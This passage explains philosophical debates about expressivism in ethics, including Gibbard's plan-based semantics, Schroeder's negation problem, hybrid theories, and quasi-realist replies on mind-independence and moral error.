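Accepting the premises rules out every system except A, which forbids getting your brother to torment the cat. If Leo accepts them but rejects the conclusion, he rules out A as well and has no system left. In this model, an argument is valid when its conclusion leaves open every system that its premises leave open.

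The model also shows when an argument is invalid. Suppose someone accepts the "if" sentence and "Getting your little brother to torment the cat is bad", and concludes that tormenting the cat is bad. The premises leave open {A, C, D} ∩ {A, C} = {A, C}. System C allows tormenting the cat, so the conclusion doesn't follow. This is correct, because it might be fine to do something yourself but bad to involve a child.

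"Tormenting the cat is bad" stands for the set {A, B} both on its own and after "if", so its meaning stays constant, as Geach demanded. The word "if" always combines two sets by keeping every system that is outside the first or inside the second. Here that gives {C, D} together with {A, C}. The result includes D, which forbids neither act, so a person can accept the "if" sentence without disapproving of anything.

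Geach's own premise was the more general claim that if doing a thing is bad, getting your little brother to do it is bad. Blackburn's 1984 translation has no obvious way to handle the general word "thing", but Gibbard's model can handle it. Suppose the only acts are tormenting the cat, teasing the dog, and getting your brother to do either. Sixteen systems are then possible, and the general premise leaves open the nine that forbid getting your brother to do whatever they forbid you to do. Adding "Tormenting the cat is bad" reduces the nine to three, which differ about the dog but all forbid getting your brother to torment the cat.

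The example treats "bad" as if it just meant "forbidden". Gibbard explained "wrong" in terms of guilt and resentment, so for that word the systems would specify when those feelings are allowed, but the sets would work the same way.

### Adding facts

Most moral reasoning also depends on facts. For example, a girl might reason that hurting cats is bad, that pulling the cat's tail hurts it, and that pulling its tail is therefore bad. To represent this argument, Gibbard paired each system of norms with a possible world, a complete way things might be. A simplified version needs two worlds, one in which pulling the tail hurts the cat and one in which it doesn't, and two systems, one that forbids hurting cats and one that forbids nothing.

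| | System that forbids hurting cats | System that forbids nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **World where pulling the tail hurts** | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
| **World where it does not hurt** | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |

The ordinary factual sentence "Pulling the cat's tail hurts it" leaves open pairs 1 and 2, whatever the norms are. "Hurting cats is bad" leaves open pairs 1 and 3, whatever the facts are. Only pair 1 is in both sets. It is also the only pair in which the norms, applied to the facts, forbid pulling the cat's tail, so the girl's conclusion follows. If she later finds out that the cat doesn't mind, she can give up the conclusion and keep her norms.

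The same method applies to the sentence about Mrs Thatcher. The sentence rules out every pair in which she is evil according to the norms, given the facts about her, and loses the election. The speaker's state of mind is neither purely a belief nor purely an attitude. The speaker might rule out some of the remaining pairs because of an opinion poll and others because she changes her standards for judging politicians.

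### From norms to plans

In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard kept this structure but replaced systems of norms with plans. To think that an act is the thing to do in a situation is, roughly, to plan to do it in that situation. Each pair now contains a complete plan, which Gibbard called a hyperplan, that settles what to do, or what one may do, in every situation anyone could be in. Nobody has such a plan, just as nobody has an opinion about every fact. An ordinary person's partial plans correspond to the set of hyperplans she could still adopt without changing her mind about anything.

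The table for the father's argument works the same way if "forbidden" means "ruled out by the plan" and "allowed" means "permitted by the plan". If Leo plans never to torment the cat, and rules out every plan that avoids tormenting it but permits getting his brother to do it, the only one of the four plans left is the one that avoids both.

Comparing moral judgements to plans helps expressivists answer the complaint that Leo's fault is only a moral one. Suppose he plans to be in both Leeds and London at noon. His plans are faulty whatever his moral views are, even if he approves of people who make such plans. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Mark Schroeder counts intentions to do incompatible things, along with contradictory beliefs, among the clearest cases of real inconsistency. If moral judgements are like intentions, expressivists can appeal to a kind of conflict that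 everyone already recognises.

However, Gibbard needs an unusually broad notion of planning. In Ross's example, someone says that Brutus ought not to have killed Caesar. On Gibbard's account, she is planning what to do in case she is Brutus, with his knowledge and in his circumstances. She will never be in that situation, and ordinary plans are for situations that people think they may face. But people also rehearse decisions they will never have to make, for instance when they argue about what a general should have done in a past battle. Calling this planning stretches the word, though perhaps not so far that it loses its meaning.

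### Does the model explain the logic or copy it?

Gibbard's model gives moral words a constant meaning and yields the right verdicts on many arguments, including those that mix morals and facts. Critics say that Gibbard assumes what expressivists were supposed to explain. In the model, Leo's attitudes are inconsistent because no system remains when he accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion. But no system remains because we left any system that both forbids and allows the same act off the list at the start. Geach's challenge was to explain why the attitudes themselves are inconsistent, and we cannot explain that with a list drawn up to exclude inconsistent combinations.

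We can see the worry by applying the model to Dreier's invented word. We could list "hiyo systems", each of which marks some people as hiyo and the rest as not hiyo, and let "Bob is hiyo" stand for the set of systems that mark Bob as hiyo. "If Bob is hiyo, then Carol is hiyo" and "Bob is hiyo" would then entail "Carol is hiyo", by the same calculation as in the father's argument. The sets can represent a word's logic once we know that it has one, but we would still need to know what state of mind somebody is in when she rules out a hiyo system, and why she can't coherently rule out all of them.

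Gibbard can point out that everyone uses such lists. Philosophers often represent beliefs by sets of possible worlds, and no possible world is both rainy and not rainy at the same place and time. A realist can explain this, because a belief is meant to match the world and the world cannot be both ways. Gibbard started instead from the idea that people can disagree with a plan, whether someone else's or their own from yesterday, and he used such disagreement to explain what it is to rule out a plan. This may be a reasonable place to start, because anyone who has changed her mind about what to do knows what it is like to reject a plan. But a critic can reply that disagreement between attitudes was part of what Geach had asked expressivists to explain.

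The appeal to ordinary plans is most convincing when one plan is to do something and the other is not to do it, and less convincing when someone judges only that an act is permissible. In the table, someone who thinks that tormenting the cat is not bad leaves open systems C and D. She need not plan to torment the cat, so she and Leo may plan to do the same things. Her attitude is also more than a lack of Leo's disapproval, because a person who has never thought about cats lacks it too. The model shows which systems she rules out, but not what attitude she has or why it conflicts with Leo's. Philosophers call this the negation problem, and Schroeder later tried to solve it.

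## Moral words and "not"

"Not" looks easier to explain than "if". "Murdering is wrong" and "Murdering is not wrong" obviously contradict each other. Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, argued that expressivists should explain this contradiction before anything more complicated, and called it a major embarrassment that none of them had managed to.

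"Grass is green" and "Grass is not green" contradict each other because the world cannot be the way both sentences describe it. An expressivist cannot explain the conflict between "Murder is wrong" and "Murder is not wrong" in this way, since on her view neither sentence describes the world. She has to say instead which attitude each sentence expresses, and why nobody can coherently have both attitudes.

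### Three places for "not"

Take the sentence "Jon thinks that murdering is wrong". Nicholas Unwin pointed out in 1999 that "not" can go in three different places in it. If Jon does not think that murdering is wrong, he may never have considered the matter. If he thinks that murdering is not wrong, he has considered it and thinks that people may murder. If he thinks that *not* murdering is wrong, he thinks that people have to murder. But an expressivist who explains "wrong" by disapproval has only two places for "not":

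| What Jon thinks | The same in terms of disapproval |
|---|---|
| Jon thinks that murdering is wrong | Jon disapproves of murdering |
| Jon does **not** think that murdering is wrong | Jon does **not** disapprove of murdering |
| Jon thinks that murdering is **not** wrong | ? |
| Jon thinks that **not** murdering is wrong | Jon disapproves of **not** murdering |

Schroeder proves that the missing entry can't be disapproval of something else if disapproval works like intention, so that it is inconsistent to disapprove of two incompatible things. Suppose that "Whistling is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some act, X, and that "Not whistling is not wrong" expresses disapproval of another act, Y. For disapproval of X to conflict with disapproval of whistling, X must be incompatible with whistling. Likewise, Y must be incompatible with not whistling. So anyone who does X is not whistling,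 anyone who does Y is whistling, and nobody can do both. Disapproving of both would then be inconsistent. But most people think that whistling is not wrong and that not whistling is not wrong either, and they are not contradicting themselves.

Expressivists could instead say that "Murdering is not wrong" expresses a different attitude, such as tolerance, as Blackburn did in 1988. Schroeder accepts that they can account for the sentence this way, but thinks it leaves unexplained why the sentence contradicts "Murdering is wrong". He imagines a woman who believes in two separate properties, permissibility and impermissibility, neither of which she can define in terms of the other. She adds that nothing can have both, and that by "not permissible" she just means "impermissible". She hasn't explained why the two properties exclude each other, and the meaning of "not" plays no part in her account.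 Expressivists who say that disapproval and tolerance exclude each other are in the same position.

Schroeder distinguishes two ways states of mind can conflict. Believing that the shop is open conflicts with believing that it is closed because they are the same attitude, belief, towards incompatible objects. He calls this A-type inconsistency, and intentions can conflict in this way too. Disapproving of murder and tolerating murder would conflict as different attitudes towards the same object, which he calls B-type inconsistency. He thinks there are few good examples of B-type inconsistency, so expressivists should not take it for granted.

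Expressivists would also need infinitely many attitudes. The attitude that "Murdering is wrong and stealing is wrong" expresses is neither plain disapproval nor tolerance, so it must be a further attitude. The negation of that sentence needs another one, and so on. Horgan and Timmons accepted this consequence in 2006 and proposed an infinite hierarchy of attitudes, each defined by what it conflicts with. Schroeder objects that such definitions specify what the attitudes would have to be like but give no reason to think that anyone has them.

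### Being undecided and not minding

The complete plans in Gibbard's model could require an act, permit it, or rule it out. But on Schroeder's reading, Gibbard assumed in 2003 that a person with a complete plan is never neutral between doing something and not doing it.

This assumption causes trouble with an act like eating meat. If nobody with a complete plan is neutral, every such plan rules out either eating meat or not eating it. "Eating meat is wrong" leaves open only the plans that rule out eating it, so "Eating meat is not wrong" must leave open all the others, which rule out *not* eating it. Someone who merely thinks that people may eat meat would therefore think that vegetarians are doing wrong.

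James Dreier proposed a remedy in *Negation for expressivists* (2006). As Schroeder describes it, Dreier let people with complete plans be indifferent, though never undecided. An indifferent person has made up her mind that it doesn't matter which she does, while an undecided person hasn't made up her mind. This adds plans that treat eating meat and not eating it as equally good:

| View about eating meat | Plans that rule out eating it | Plans that treat both as equally good | Plans that rule out not eating it |
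|---|---|---|---|
| It is wrong | Open | Closed | Closed |
| It is not wrong | Closed | Open | Open |
| Not eating it is wrong | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Undecided | Open | Open | Open |

All four views now differ. But Dreier himself saw that expressivists might have to explain the difference between indifference and indecision before they could use it, because neither state inclines a person either way. Schroeder also objects that, in the table, someone who thinks that eating meat is wrong has to disagree with someone who is indifferent about it. Expressivists were supposed to explain this conflict between disapproval and tolerance.

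### Adding the missing place

Schroeder starts his own solution by asking why "green" causes no such trouble. Suppose that "Grass is green" expressed a simple attitude towards grass, called believing-green. "Jon believes-green grass" would have no place for the "not" in "Jon thinks that grass is not green". In fact the attitude has two parts, belief and the property of being green, and "not" can go between them.

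Schroeder therefore splits disapproval into two parts as well. One is a general positive attitude that he calls being for. Someone who is for doing something will tend to do it, other things being equal. The other part is a relation to the act, and his example is blaming people for it. "Murdering is wrong" then expresses being for blaming for murdering, and the table has no gap:

| What Jon thinks | The same in terms of being for |
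|---|---|
| Jon thinks that murdering is wrong | Jon is for blaming for murdering |
| Jon does **not** think that murdering is wrong | Jon is **not** for blaming for murdering |
| Jon thinks that murdering is **not** wrong | Jon is for **not** blaming for murdering |
| Jon thinks that **not** murdering is wrong | Jon is for blaming for **not** murdering |

On this account, disapproval and tolerance are the same attitude, being for, held towards two incompatible things, blaming and not blaming. The account assumes only that, as with intention, it is inconsistent to be for two things that nobody can do together.

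The method works for other logical words too. Suppose Leo thinks that tormenting the cat is wrong, and that if it is, getting his little brother to do it is wrong. Call blaming for the first act A and blaming for the second B. Leo is for A, and he is for either not doing A or doing B. If he denies that getting his brother to do it is wrong, he is also for not doing B. Nobody can do everything Leo is then for, because A and "not A or B" together require B. So Geach's argument is valid on this account, and the explanation relies only on ordinary logic and one feature of one attitude.

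The choice of blaming seems to matter more than Schroeder suggests. He says that it is only an example, and that being for *avoiding* murder might do just as well. But if avoiding whistling is simply not whistling, then someone who thinks that whistling is not wrong would be for whistling, and the account would again fail to distinguish what people may do from what they must do. Blaming doesn't have this problem, but Beddor (2022), in *Noncognitivism Without Expressivism*, raises another one for a similar account of "ought". Cara doesn't care whether people give to charity, and thinks it is not the case that they ought to. If "ought" expresses a desire that people praise those who give, Cara must want people *not* to praise them, but she may not care about that either.

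### What happens to ordinary beliefs

People also combine moral and factual sentences, as in "Stealing is wrong or the bridge is open". Anyone who accepts this sentence and denies both halves is inconsistent. If all inconsistency consists in having one attitude towards incompatible things, then the mixed sentence and its two halves must all express the same attitude. "Stealing is wrong" expresses being for something, so "The bridge is open" has to as well.

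In *Being For* (2008), Schroeder followed this through, first proposing that to believe that the bridge is open is to be for proceeding as if it is open, which means treating the matter as settled when deciding what to do. But the problem with "not" then returns. By his rule, "The bridge is not open" should express being for *not* proceeding as if the bridge is open. A driver who has heard conflicting reports may be in that state without believing that the bridge is not open.

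Schroeder's remedy was to treat every belief as a pair of attitudes. Someone who believes that the bridge is open is for proceeding as if it is open, and is also for not proceeding as if it is closed. If we negate what she is for in each case, she is for not proceeding as if the bridge is open and for proceeding as if it is closed, which is the belief that the bridge is closed. Moral judgements then need two parts as well, so Schroeder counted the same part twice.

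The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this ironic, because non-cognitivists began by separating moral language from descriptive language, but on Schroeder's account both express the same non-cognitive attitude. Mabrito (2009), in a review also titled *Being For*, reports that even the revised account needs further devices to give complex factual sentences the right content. Schroeder also expected trouble with tense and with words such as "might" and "must". He is not an expressivist, and concluded that one ought "to wonder whether the benefits of expressivism are worth the costs".

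Schroeder's conclusion counts against expressivism in general only if expressivists have no other way to explain negation. He thinks they have none, because the problem comes from a lack of structure and can be solved only by adding some. Expressivists have mostly agreed that his system is not a promising approach, but they don't agree that it is their only option.

### Other explanations of the conflict

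Expressivists could instead accept B-type inconsistency. Schroeder mentions two apparent examples: believing something while doubting it, and intending to do something while believing that you won't. He suspects that both reduce to A-type inconsistency. Derek Baker and Jack Woods argued in 2015 that such conflicts between different attitudes are common enough for expressivists to rely on.

Mabrito thinks that whatever explains why contradictory beliefs conflict will probably explain these cases too. If people who believe something aim to accept a truth, then two contradictory beliefs conflict because their aims cannot both succeed. Similarly, disapproving of stealing might involve aiming to bring about blame for it, and tolerating stealing might involve aiming not to bring about blame for it. These aims cannot both succeed either, although the attitudes differ. Mabrito offers this only as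 a sketch, but he rightly adds that Schroeder has no explanation of A-type inconsistency and just assumes that the attitude of being for displays it.

*Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem* (2021) takes a single B-type conflict as basic, between assenting to something and dissenting from it, and uses it to explain what "not" means. This avoids an endless list of unexplained conflicts. The paper gives up on explaining the basic conflict in simpler terms, but argues that Schroeder's approach is no better off because it also has to take something for granted.

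The missing place for "not" might also be in the moral words themselves. *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem for Expressivism* (2014) argues that the same problem arises for non-moral sentences that contain a hidden word of quantity, and disappears once we make that word explicit. "Forbidden", "permissible" and "required" are related rather like "never", "sometimes" and "always". "It never rains" has places for "not" that are hard to see until we rewrite it as "At no time does it rain". On this view, Schroeder was right to ask for more structure, but he put it in the attitude when it belongs in words like "forbidden".

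Alex Silk, following a suggestion of Dreier's, uses preferences to explain the logic of moral sentences. A person can rank not eating meat above eating it, rank the two level, or not have ranked them at all. The difference between the last two states shows in what people do. Someone who ranks two jobs level will take the one that pays £10 more, while someone who is undecided may stay undecided. Ranking one option both above another and level with it is also clearly incoherent. Silk's explanation relies on such rules for coherent preferences, so he has to take the rules for granted.

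Beddor considers this the most promising form of expressivism but objects that "ought" doesn't always express the speaker's preferences. "Hospital visitors ought to leave by 8pm" can be true because of the hospital's rules, whatever the speaker wants. Silk could limit his account to moral uses of "ought", but then the word would work in two different ways, and Beddor sees no linguistic evidence that it does.

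### Moral thoughts as by-products

All these proposals are meant to show that moral reasoning makes sense. Shiller gives up that aim in *The Unity of Moral Attitudes*. He thinks the concept *wrong* has a function only in simple judgements, such as that it is wrong to collect trophies of endangered animals, where it influences what people do. But the mind can combine concepts freely, so people also think that it is *not* wrong to collect trophies of extinct animals. This thought doesn't move anyone to act, and it may have no function at all. It counts as a moral thought only because *wrong* is one of its ingredients, which is why Shiller calls his theory a recipe semantics.

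Shiller compares complex moral thoughts to daydreams. A daydream about a horse does not help anyone deal with horses. It is about a horse because it contains a concept that people use elsewhere to keep track of horses. Similarly, he regards complex moral thoughts as accidental by-products of the mental mechanisms that produce simple ones.

Shiller's view easily accounts for hoping that one did the right thing, or wondering whether one did, which most expressivists find difficult to explain. But expressivists wanted to know why it is a mistake to accept both "Murdering is wrong" and "Murdering is not wrong". Shiller can say that the two thoughts have the form of a contradiction, and that people treat them like contradictory beliefs. This may explain why people reason as they do without showing that they are right to. Shiller admits that his view shares some of the spirit of error theory.

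### Leaving ordinary semantics alone

Other philosophers think that expressivists took on the wrong task. A semantic theory assigns meanings to words and explains how they combine into sentences. Why a word has its meaning is a different question. For example, a semantic theory may include the claim that "water" refers to water, while the history of people's dealings with water explains why it does. In *Higher-Order Expressivism*, Bex-Priestley (2018) lists Michael Ridge, Matthew Chrisman and Silk among those who treat expressivism as an answer to this further question.

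On their approach, an expressivist can use the same semantics as everyone else. "Not" means the same in "Murdering is not wrong" as in "Grass is not green". "Wrong" is special because the expressivist explains how it came to have its meaning in terms of attitudes such as disapproval, whereas an explanation of "green" would refer to beliefs about colour.

This gives up the claim that moral sentences need a semantics of their own, which for many expressivists was the point of the theory. It also may not solve the problem. Jon can think that murdering is not wrong without saying anything, and if moral judgements are attitudes, expressivists still have to say which attitude that thought is. Bex-Priestley goes further and denies that expressivism is a theory of language at all. He defines it as the view that moral beliefs are necessarily desire-like states.

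Beddor rejects expressivism. He thinks that moral sentences describe the world, but that moral *beliefs* are desire-like. "People ought to give to charity" means, roughly, that people give to charity in the best of the nearby possible situations, where the context supplies the standard for "best". But when we say that Ana *believes* that people ought to give, we use Ana's own desires as the standard. Kalderon had already combined a descriptive semantics with non-cognitivism, but only by treating moral assertions as a kind of pretence, whereas Beddor treats them as real assertions.

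On Beddor's account, Ana's moral beliefs depend on her desires but are not beliefs about them. Suppose she wants only that people's lives go well, but her psychoanalyst has convinced her that she cares only about possessions. She then sees a drowning child whom she can save by ruining her clothes. If her moral beliefs were about her desires, she would believe that she ought to let the child drown. On Beddor's account, she believes that she ought to save the child, because her actual desires favour doing so.

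The account also distinguishes Cara from Dev, who is undecided. Cara doesn't mind whether people give to charity, whatever the facts are. Dev wants people to give if giving relieves suffering and doesn't mind otherwise, but he doesn't know whether it does. So Cara thinks it is not the case that people ought to give, while Dev merely doesn't think that they ought to. But Dev is undecided only because he lacks a fact. On Beddor's definitions, anyone who knew all the relevant facts would count as having decided, although people often seem to know the facts and still wonder what is right.

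There is also a problem about communication. If Ana's desires set the standard for "best" when she says that people ought to give, a hearer can believe what she says without coming to share her desire. Yet she normally wants him to believe that people ought to give, which on this account means having the desire. Beddor calls this a serious concern and sketches two replies. One is that hearers normally come to share the moral belief when they accept what the speaker has said.

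### Describing and expressing at once

Hybrid theorists, who think moral words both describe acts and express attitudes, have a more direct way to fill the gap in Jon's table. Suppose "wrong" attributes the property of causing needless suffering and also expresses disapproval of whatever has that property. If Jon thinks murdering is not wrong, he believes it lacks this property but still disapproves of anything that has it. "Murdering is wrong" and "Murdering is not wrong" contradict each other for the same reason that the sentences about grass do.

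The conclusion of a moral argument expresses an attitude as well as a belief, so the premises must commit the speaker to both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that expressing the same *kind* of attitude in the premises is not enough. For example, a premise that expresses disapproval of cheating doesn't commit the speaker to disapproving of lying, so it can't support a conclusion that expresses disapproval of lying. The simplest solution is for "wrong" to express disapproval of the same thing wherever it occurs, even after "not" or "if".

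In Ridge's 2006 version, the property that "wrong" attributes depends on what the speaker disapproves of. If her attitudes change between the first premise and the conclusion, "wrong" may change meaning during the argument, which is the fault Geach accused the emotivists of.

David Copp and Daniel Boisvert avoid this by taking slurs, whose descriptive meaning is fixed, as their model. But slurs behave differently from moral words in reports of what people think. Someone who uses a slur to report Sarah's opinion usually expresses his own contempt, while someone who says "Sarah thinks that cursing is wrong" reports Sarah's disapproval and need not share it. Hybrid theorists need the attitude to be Sarah's, because it is supposed to explain why she doesn't curse.

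Critics can also say that hybrid theories give up what made expressivism attractive. Expressivists did not have to say which property wrongness is or how people detect it, but anyone who holds that "wrong" describes acts does. The descriptive part also accounts for nearly all the logical relations between moral sentences, and a realist can accept the expressive part. Copp, for example, argued in 2001 that a cognitivist can explain the link between moral judgement and motivation by saying that moral words also express attitudes.

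A hybrid theorist can answer that the property may be an ordinary one, such as causing needless suffering. On her view, "wrong" also expresses an attitude, which may explain why it can seem possible to know that an act causes needless suffering and still wonder whether it is wrong. She can add that some of the pure expressivists' own arguments don't establish pure expressivism. *Expression for Expressivists* observes that, without further premises, the argument from motivation at best supports a hybrid theory. If moral judgements move people because they involve an attitude, it doesn't follow that they involve nothing else.

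In 2013, Teemu Toppinen and Schroeder each proposed a newer kind of hybrid theory, in which a moral judgement consists in a relation between the belief and the attitude. For example, Jon may judge that murdering is wrong by disapproving of acts that cause needless suffering and believing that murdering is one of them. Bex-Priestley defends a theory of this kind and argues that pure expressivists are unlikely to solve the embedding problem without one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such theories seem to retreat somewhat from the hope that a descriptive part of the judgement could account for its logic. To that extent, their defenders still have to explain why two such combinations of belief and attitude can contradict each other, which was the original difficulty about disapproval and tolerance.

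## Would kicking dogs be wrong if everyone approved of it?

Simon Blackburn wanted to show that expressivists can say everything ordinary people say about morals, not only sentences with "if" and "not". For example, people say that kicking dogs would still be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Philosophers call this a claim of mind-independence, because it means the wrongness doesn't depend on what anyone thinks or feels. Only a realist seems entitled to make this claim, because if people read wrongness into the kicking from their own feelings, a change in those feelings would seem to make the kicking right.

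### A town that likes kicking dogs

In a town where everyone enjoyed watching people kick dogs, the dogs would still yelp and limp. Blackburn replies that when we ask whether kicking dogs is wrong there, we answer with our own attitudes, not the townspeople's. We think about the yelping dogs and disapprove. "Kicking dogs would be wrong even if everyone approved of it" expresses this disapproval, so it is a moral claim like any other, and an expressivist can sincerely make it.

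Blackburn describes a person's moral sensibility as a function that takes beliefs about an act as input and gives an attitude as output. Most people's sensibility takes in the dog's pain and gives disapproval. Another possible sensibility takes in what people feel about kicking dogs and gives disapproval only if they disapprove. Someone who says "If everyone approved, it would be fine to kick dogs" is endorsing a sensibility like that, and Blackburn thinks decent people reject it. In his view, kicking dogs is wrong because it causes them pain, not because we disapprove of it.

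Berker (2020), in *Quasi-Dependence*, divides the reply into four steps:

1. "Kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" means the same as "If we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, it wouldn't be wrong".
2. The quasi-realist's account of "if" tells us what attitude this "if" sentence expresses.
3. The quasi-realist's account of "not" tells us what attitude its denial expresses.
4. The sentence and its denial are both moral claims. Blackburn opposes the attitude that the sentence expresses, so he denies it.

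Most critics have attacked the last step. They think "Kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" can also be a claim about ethics made from outside it, and that expressivists have to accept that claim. Blackburn answered that "talk of dependency is moral talk or nothing," so there is no such claim made from outside ethics.

The expressivist has a point. If the critic is asking why people *call* kicking dogs wrong, an expressivist can agree that their disapproval is part of the answer. If she is asking what *makes* kicking dogs wrong, that is a moral question, and the answer is the dog's pain. If she means some third question, she has to explain what it is.

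But a philosopher in the town could likewise say that kicking dogs would be fine even if everyone disapproved of it, and that decent people do not let public opinion settle such things. Blackburn can sincerely call him mistaken, but in doing so he again expresses his own attitude. So Blackburn answers the charge that expressivism makes cruelty right wherever it is popular, but he doesn't provide a standard independent of both towns' attitudes, which is what many realists were asking for.

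Berker himself attacks the first step. Suppose utilitarians are right that people are required to do whatever produces the most happiness, and suppose a certain act does. If it didn't produce the most happiness, it wouldn't be required, and if it weren't required, it wouldn't produce the most happiness. But it is required because it produces the most happiness, not the other way around. The "if" sentences are true in both directions, while the "because" sentence is true in only one. Blackburn has therefore explained the "if" sentence about dogs without explaining the "because" sentence.

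To fill the gap, Berker turns to the "because" people use to give the basis for an attitude, as in "She dislikes him because he lies". On this kind of account, someone who says that kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them might be expressing disapproval based on her belief that it hurts them. Very few people base their disapproval of kicking dogs on the belief that they disapprove of it, so an expressivist would again have good reason to deny that our disapproval makes it wrong.

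### Does expressivism turn into subjectivism?

Blackburn's reply assumes that expressivism differs from subjectivism, on which "Kicking dogs is wrong" reports the speaker's disapproval. Jackson and Pettit (1998), in *A problem for expressivism*, argue that the difference disappears once we ask how people could have learned to use the word. They start from an observation by the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. People use words by choice, and nobody can choose to use a word for something he doesn't know. If someone asked you to agree to call a certain shape "Fred" but wouldn't let you see the shape, you could not make the agreement. Their argument then goes roughly like this:

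1. People use "wrong" by convention, not as a reflex like a yawn.
2. If the convention is to use "wrong" for expressing disapproval, speakers must be able to recognise disapproval in themselves.
3. They therefore use "That is wrong" sincerely only when they believe that they disapprove.
4. A sentence that people use by convention when they believe something is true if what they believe is so.
5. Therefore, "That is wrong" is true if the speaker disapproves, as subjectivists say.

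An expressivist might reply that "Boo!" is also a conventional sign of a feeling, yet is neither true nor false. Jackson and Pettit accept this but think it needs explaining, since people could have used "Boo!" to mean "I don't like this". They say the connection between "Boo!" and people's feelings is too erratic and personal for it to be true or false. They compare it with "but". "She is poor but honest" suggests a contrast, yet is true if she is poor and honest, because the convention about the contrast is not firm enough to affect the sentence's truth. They think the conventions for moral words are much firmer.

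In *Does Expressivism Have Subjectivist Consequences?*, Schroeder (2010) answers that their argument would prove too much. People sincerely say "Grass is green" only when they believe it is. If a sentence were true whenever its speaker met the conditions for using it, "Grass is green" would be true whenever the speaker believed it, which nobody accepts. According to Schroeder, the central idea of expressivism is that "Stealing is wrong" is related to disapproval of stealing exactly as "Grass is green" is related to the belief that grass is green. So expressivists don't have to say that stealing would be fine if they didn't disapprove of it, just as the rest of us don't have to say that grass would stop being green if we stopped believing it was.

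He uses the same comparison against a more cautious argument by Russ Shafer-Landau. It would be odd for an expressivist to say "Stealing is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it", or "I disapprove of stealing, but it isn't wrong". Shafer-Landau concluded that expressivists must accept "Stealing is wrong if and only if I disapprove of it". But it is just as odd to say "The earth is round, but I don't believe it", and that oddness doesn't make the shape of the earth depend on anyone's beliefs.

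The comparison with grass breaks Jackson and Pettit's fourth step, but it doesn't explain what it is to express an attitude. They pointed out that someone who says "Snow is white" reports the colour of snow, not her belief. If "Giving to charity is right" worked in the same way, it would report the content of the speaker's attitude, perhaps that people give to charity, which is plainly not what it means. An expressivist has to say that moral sentences are like "Snow is white" in expressing a state of mind but unlike it in how they get their meaning.

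Jackson and Pettit (2003) repeat in *Locke, Expressivism, Conditionals* that people can hardly learn to call things good when they have no idea what their own attitudes are. This seems to misdescribe how people learn moral words. A father who tells his daughter that kicking the dog is wrong is drawing her attention to the dog rather than to her feelings. She may come to disapprove of the kicking, and say so, without asking herself whether she disapproves.

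### Truth, facts and properties

Jackson and Pettit were criticising a view on which moral sentences are neither true nor false. Blackburn came to think that expressivists can call moral sentences true in the minimalist's thin sense. Suppose Fred thinks lying is wrong and Susan thinks it is not. If Fred's "Lying is wrong" expresses disapproval of lying, so does his "It is true that lying is wrong". Fred can't call both his judgement and Susan's true, because he would then have to disapprove of lying and also tolerate it.

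Minimalists can treat other words the same way. *Realist-Expressivism* (Copp 2001) describes views on which "There is a property of rightness" means only that some things are right, and "Fred believes that some things are right" means only that Fred is disposed to say so. A minimalist can add that "It is a fact that lying is wrong" is another way of saying that lying is wrong. An expressivist who accepts all this can say that Fred's belief is true, that what he believes is a fact, and that lying has the property of being wrong.

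Blackburn called this the fast track to quasi-realism. On the slow track, expressivists explain one construction at a time, as he tried to do for "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the slow track is much harder, but Blackburn said that taking it makes the fast track more secure. James Dreier's example of an invented word, "hiyo", suggests that the fast track needs this help.

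### What still separates expressivists from realists

In 2004, Dreier pointed out that minimalism could make expressivism impossible to distinguish from realism, and called this the problem of creeping minimalism. A realist might try to state the disagreement by saying that moral sentences can be true, that they state facts, that these facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes, and that wrongness is a real property. The expressivist agrees with all of this, because he reads words like "fact" and "property" in a minimalist sense that commits him to very little, and because he accepts mind-independence as a moral claim. If the realist insists that wrongness is *really* a property, the expressivist can say that too.

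Dreier's own solution was to look at how each side explains moral judgement. According to Golub's summary in *Metasemantic expressivism and the question of realism part 2*, realists appeal to moral facts and properties, while expressivists appeal to desire-like attitudes. If Jane thinks that hurting the cat is wrong, a realist may say that she represents the act as having the property of wrongness, while an expressivist may say that she disapproves of it or plans not to do such things. The expressivist can also say that the act is wrong and that this is a fact, but he doesn't need the fact to explain what Jane thinks. Similarly, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* says that quasi-realists deny that moral facts are explanatory.

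This solution needs some care, because error theorists, who think there are no moral facts, also explain Jane's judgement without them but aren't expressivists. Dreier could reply that an error theorist still has to mention wrongness to say what Jane believes, even while thinking that no act is wrong. Simpson (2017), in *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism*, considers Dreier's solution almost correct.

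Copp proposes that a realist takes moral words to have the same semantic role as ordinary words such as "brown" and to refer to properties that are just as robust. He admits that this is vague. An expressivist could also claim that wrongness is robust, and the realist would then need yet another word to distinguish the two views.

### Thinking that you might be mistaken

Suppose Owen says "I think kicking trees is wrong, but I might be mistaken." If there is no moral fact for him to miss, it is unclear what he is worried about. Blackburn answers that Owen is worried that some improvement in his outlook would change his mind. He might learn more about trees, think more clearly, or become more sensitive, and then stop minding if people kick them. Owen judges for himself which changes would be improvements, and he would not count the effects of a blow to the head, for example.

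Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, accepts that this explains many ordinary worries about error, but argues that it fails for a person's most basic moral views. A view is stable if its holder would keep it after any change they would consider an improvement. Suppose Owen's view that kicking dogs is wrong is stable, and so is the opposite view of Petra, who lives in the town that likes kicking dogs. Owen can say that Petra is mistaken, because he disagrees with her. But on Blackburn's account, thinking that his own view might be mistaken means thinking that some improvement might lead him to give it up, and if the view is stable, none would. Owen can therefore work out, without considering dogs at all, that if his own view is stable, it is correct, but he can't say the same about Petra's.

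A realist, by contrast, has no guarantee that her moral view would be true even if it survived every improvement, because she can think that moral facts are distinct from her own best opinion.

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had misread his account, which described what people do when they *judge* that a view is mistaken and did not say what being mistaken consists in. If "My stable views are correct" is itself a moral claim, Owen can reject it as arrogant. Sebastian Köhler answered in 2015 that Egan's challenge still arises even if we consider only judgements about error, because Blackburn still has to say what state of mind Owen is in when he judges that one of his own stable views might be wrong.

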